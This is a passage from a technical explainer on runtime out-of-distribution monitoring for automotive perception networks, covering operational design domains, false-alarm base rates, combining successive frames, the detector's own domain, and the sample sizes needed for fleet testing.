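| Outside the ODD | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the ODD | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are correct. At ten images a second, the detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

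The same detector would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of inputs from inside and outside the domain, where 95% of its alarms would be correct. Keser and colleagues use a common measure, FPR95, which is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Even a detector with a low FPR95 rejects one familiar image in twenty at that threshold. Engineers who want to use it in a car need to know how it performs at a much lower false-alarm rate.

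#### Combining successive frames

A car can wait for several alarms before it reacts. Suppose it judges groups of five frames, 1 group in 1,000 is outside the ODD, and the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame:

| Alarm if the detector flags | Outside groups caught | Inside groups falsely flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 of 5 frames | 99.9% | 0.12% | 46% |
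| at least 4 of 5 frames | 97.7% | 0.003% | 97% |

Requiring four of five frames seems to solve the problem. It catches more than the single-frame detector did, and almost every alarm is correct.

However, successive frames usually show the same road in the same light, so the errors are not independent. Suppose that something lasting, such as an unusually pale bridge, makes the detector flag every frame in 1% of the groups inside the ODD. The four-of-five rule can't remove these false alarms, which alone reduce the share of correct alarms to about 9%. If all five frames always gave the same result, the share would be 1.9% again.

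As with averaging rain readings, combining frames helps only with errors that come and go. Spacing the frames out makes them more independent but delays the alarm. Successive frames can also be checked for consistency, because a car ahead should not vanish for one frame or suddenly change size. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* describes monitors that check detected objects in this way. They can catch a flickering detection, but not a lorry that the network misses in every frame, because the network's output is then consistent.

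Some changes become visible only over a long period. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot has to detect at once, with the gradual growth of plants around a farm robot. Each image of the plants may look normal, but the average over a week can differ clearly from the training data. Engineers can use that average to decide when to retrain the network, but it comes too late to prevent an error on any particular image.

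*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a framework for learning monitors that predict from a series of observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD. The paper defines the ODD as the conditions in which using the learned component does not endanger the system. Under this definition, a monitor warns of expected danger, so it may give no warning when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for but still works safely.

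### Does the detector need its own ODD?

Many detectors are learned components, which is why Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method. Like the network that recognises fog, such a detector needs its own ODD, and using another learned detector to monitor that ODD would start an endless chain. Cheng and colleagues add that a component that checks another needs to be engineered even more rigorously than the component it checks.

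Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, accept that the detector needs its own ODD. Their detectors are uncertainty estimators, which estimate how reliable a network's output is, and they point out that the estimator's ODD is often wider than the network's. A network designed for daylight doesn't have to find pedestrians at night, but its estimator still has to report high uncertainty then. The estimator's task is easier because it can detect that an image is too dark without finding anyone in it.

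One proposal is to specify the wider domain in two ways and compare the results. Engineers set limits on conditions that people can name, such as lighting and traffic. They also collect example scenes that are clearly inside, clearly outside or close to the boundary. If a scene that everyone considers inside falls outside the written limits, either the limits or the judgement needs correcting. Testers then examine both the network's own ODD and the additional area around it.

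Each quantitative requirement has three parts: a description of the data, a measure of quality and a threshold. For the daylight network, the data might be street scenes at night, the measure the share of images flagged, and the threshold at least 95%.

Giving the estimator a wider ODD removes the need for another learned detector only if the vehicle cannot leave that ODD or can detect its boundary by simpler means. An estimator tested by day and night needs no check for daylight, and if its developers tested it only above −20 °C, a thermometer can detect the boundary. This argument is less convincing for the appearance of objects. Sicking and colleagues plot the two ODDs with conditions that people can name on one axis and everything else on the other, and they set no limits along the second axis because nobody can specify them. An unfamiliar vehicle could therefore mislead both the network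 and its estimator in weather that both ODDs permit.

Developers can also end the chain by testing the network and its detector together on recordings from ordinary driving. Cheng and colleagues suggest collecting these while the cameras are used for driver assistance, for example over a year, because people drive in all sorts of conditions, including many outside the planned ODD. To show at 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 5% of outside inputs, developers need 59 independent outside inputs, and the detector must flag them all. If 1 input in 1,000 is outside, finding 59 takes about 59,000 independent inputs. The result applies to the mix of outside conditions that the fleet met. If 58 of the 59 were snow, the result is very little evidence about smoke.
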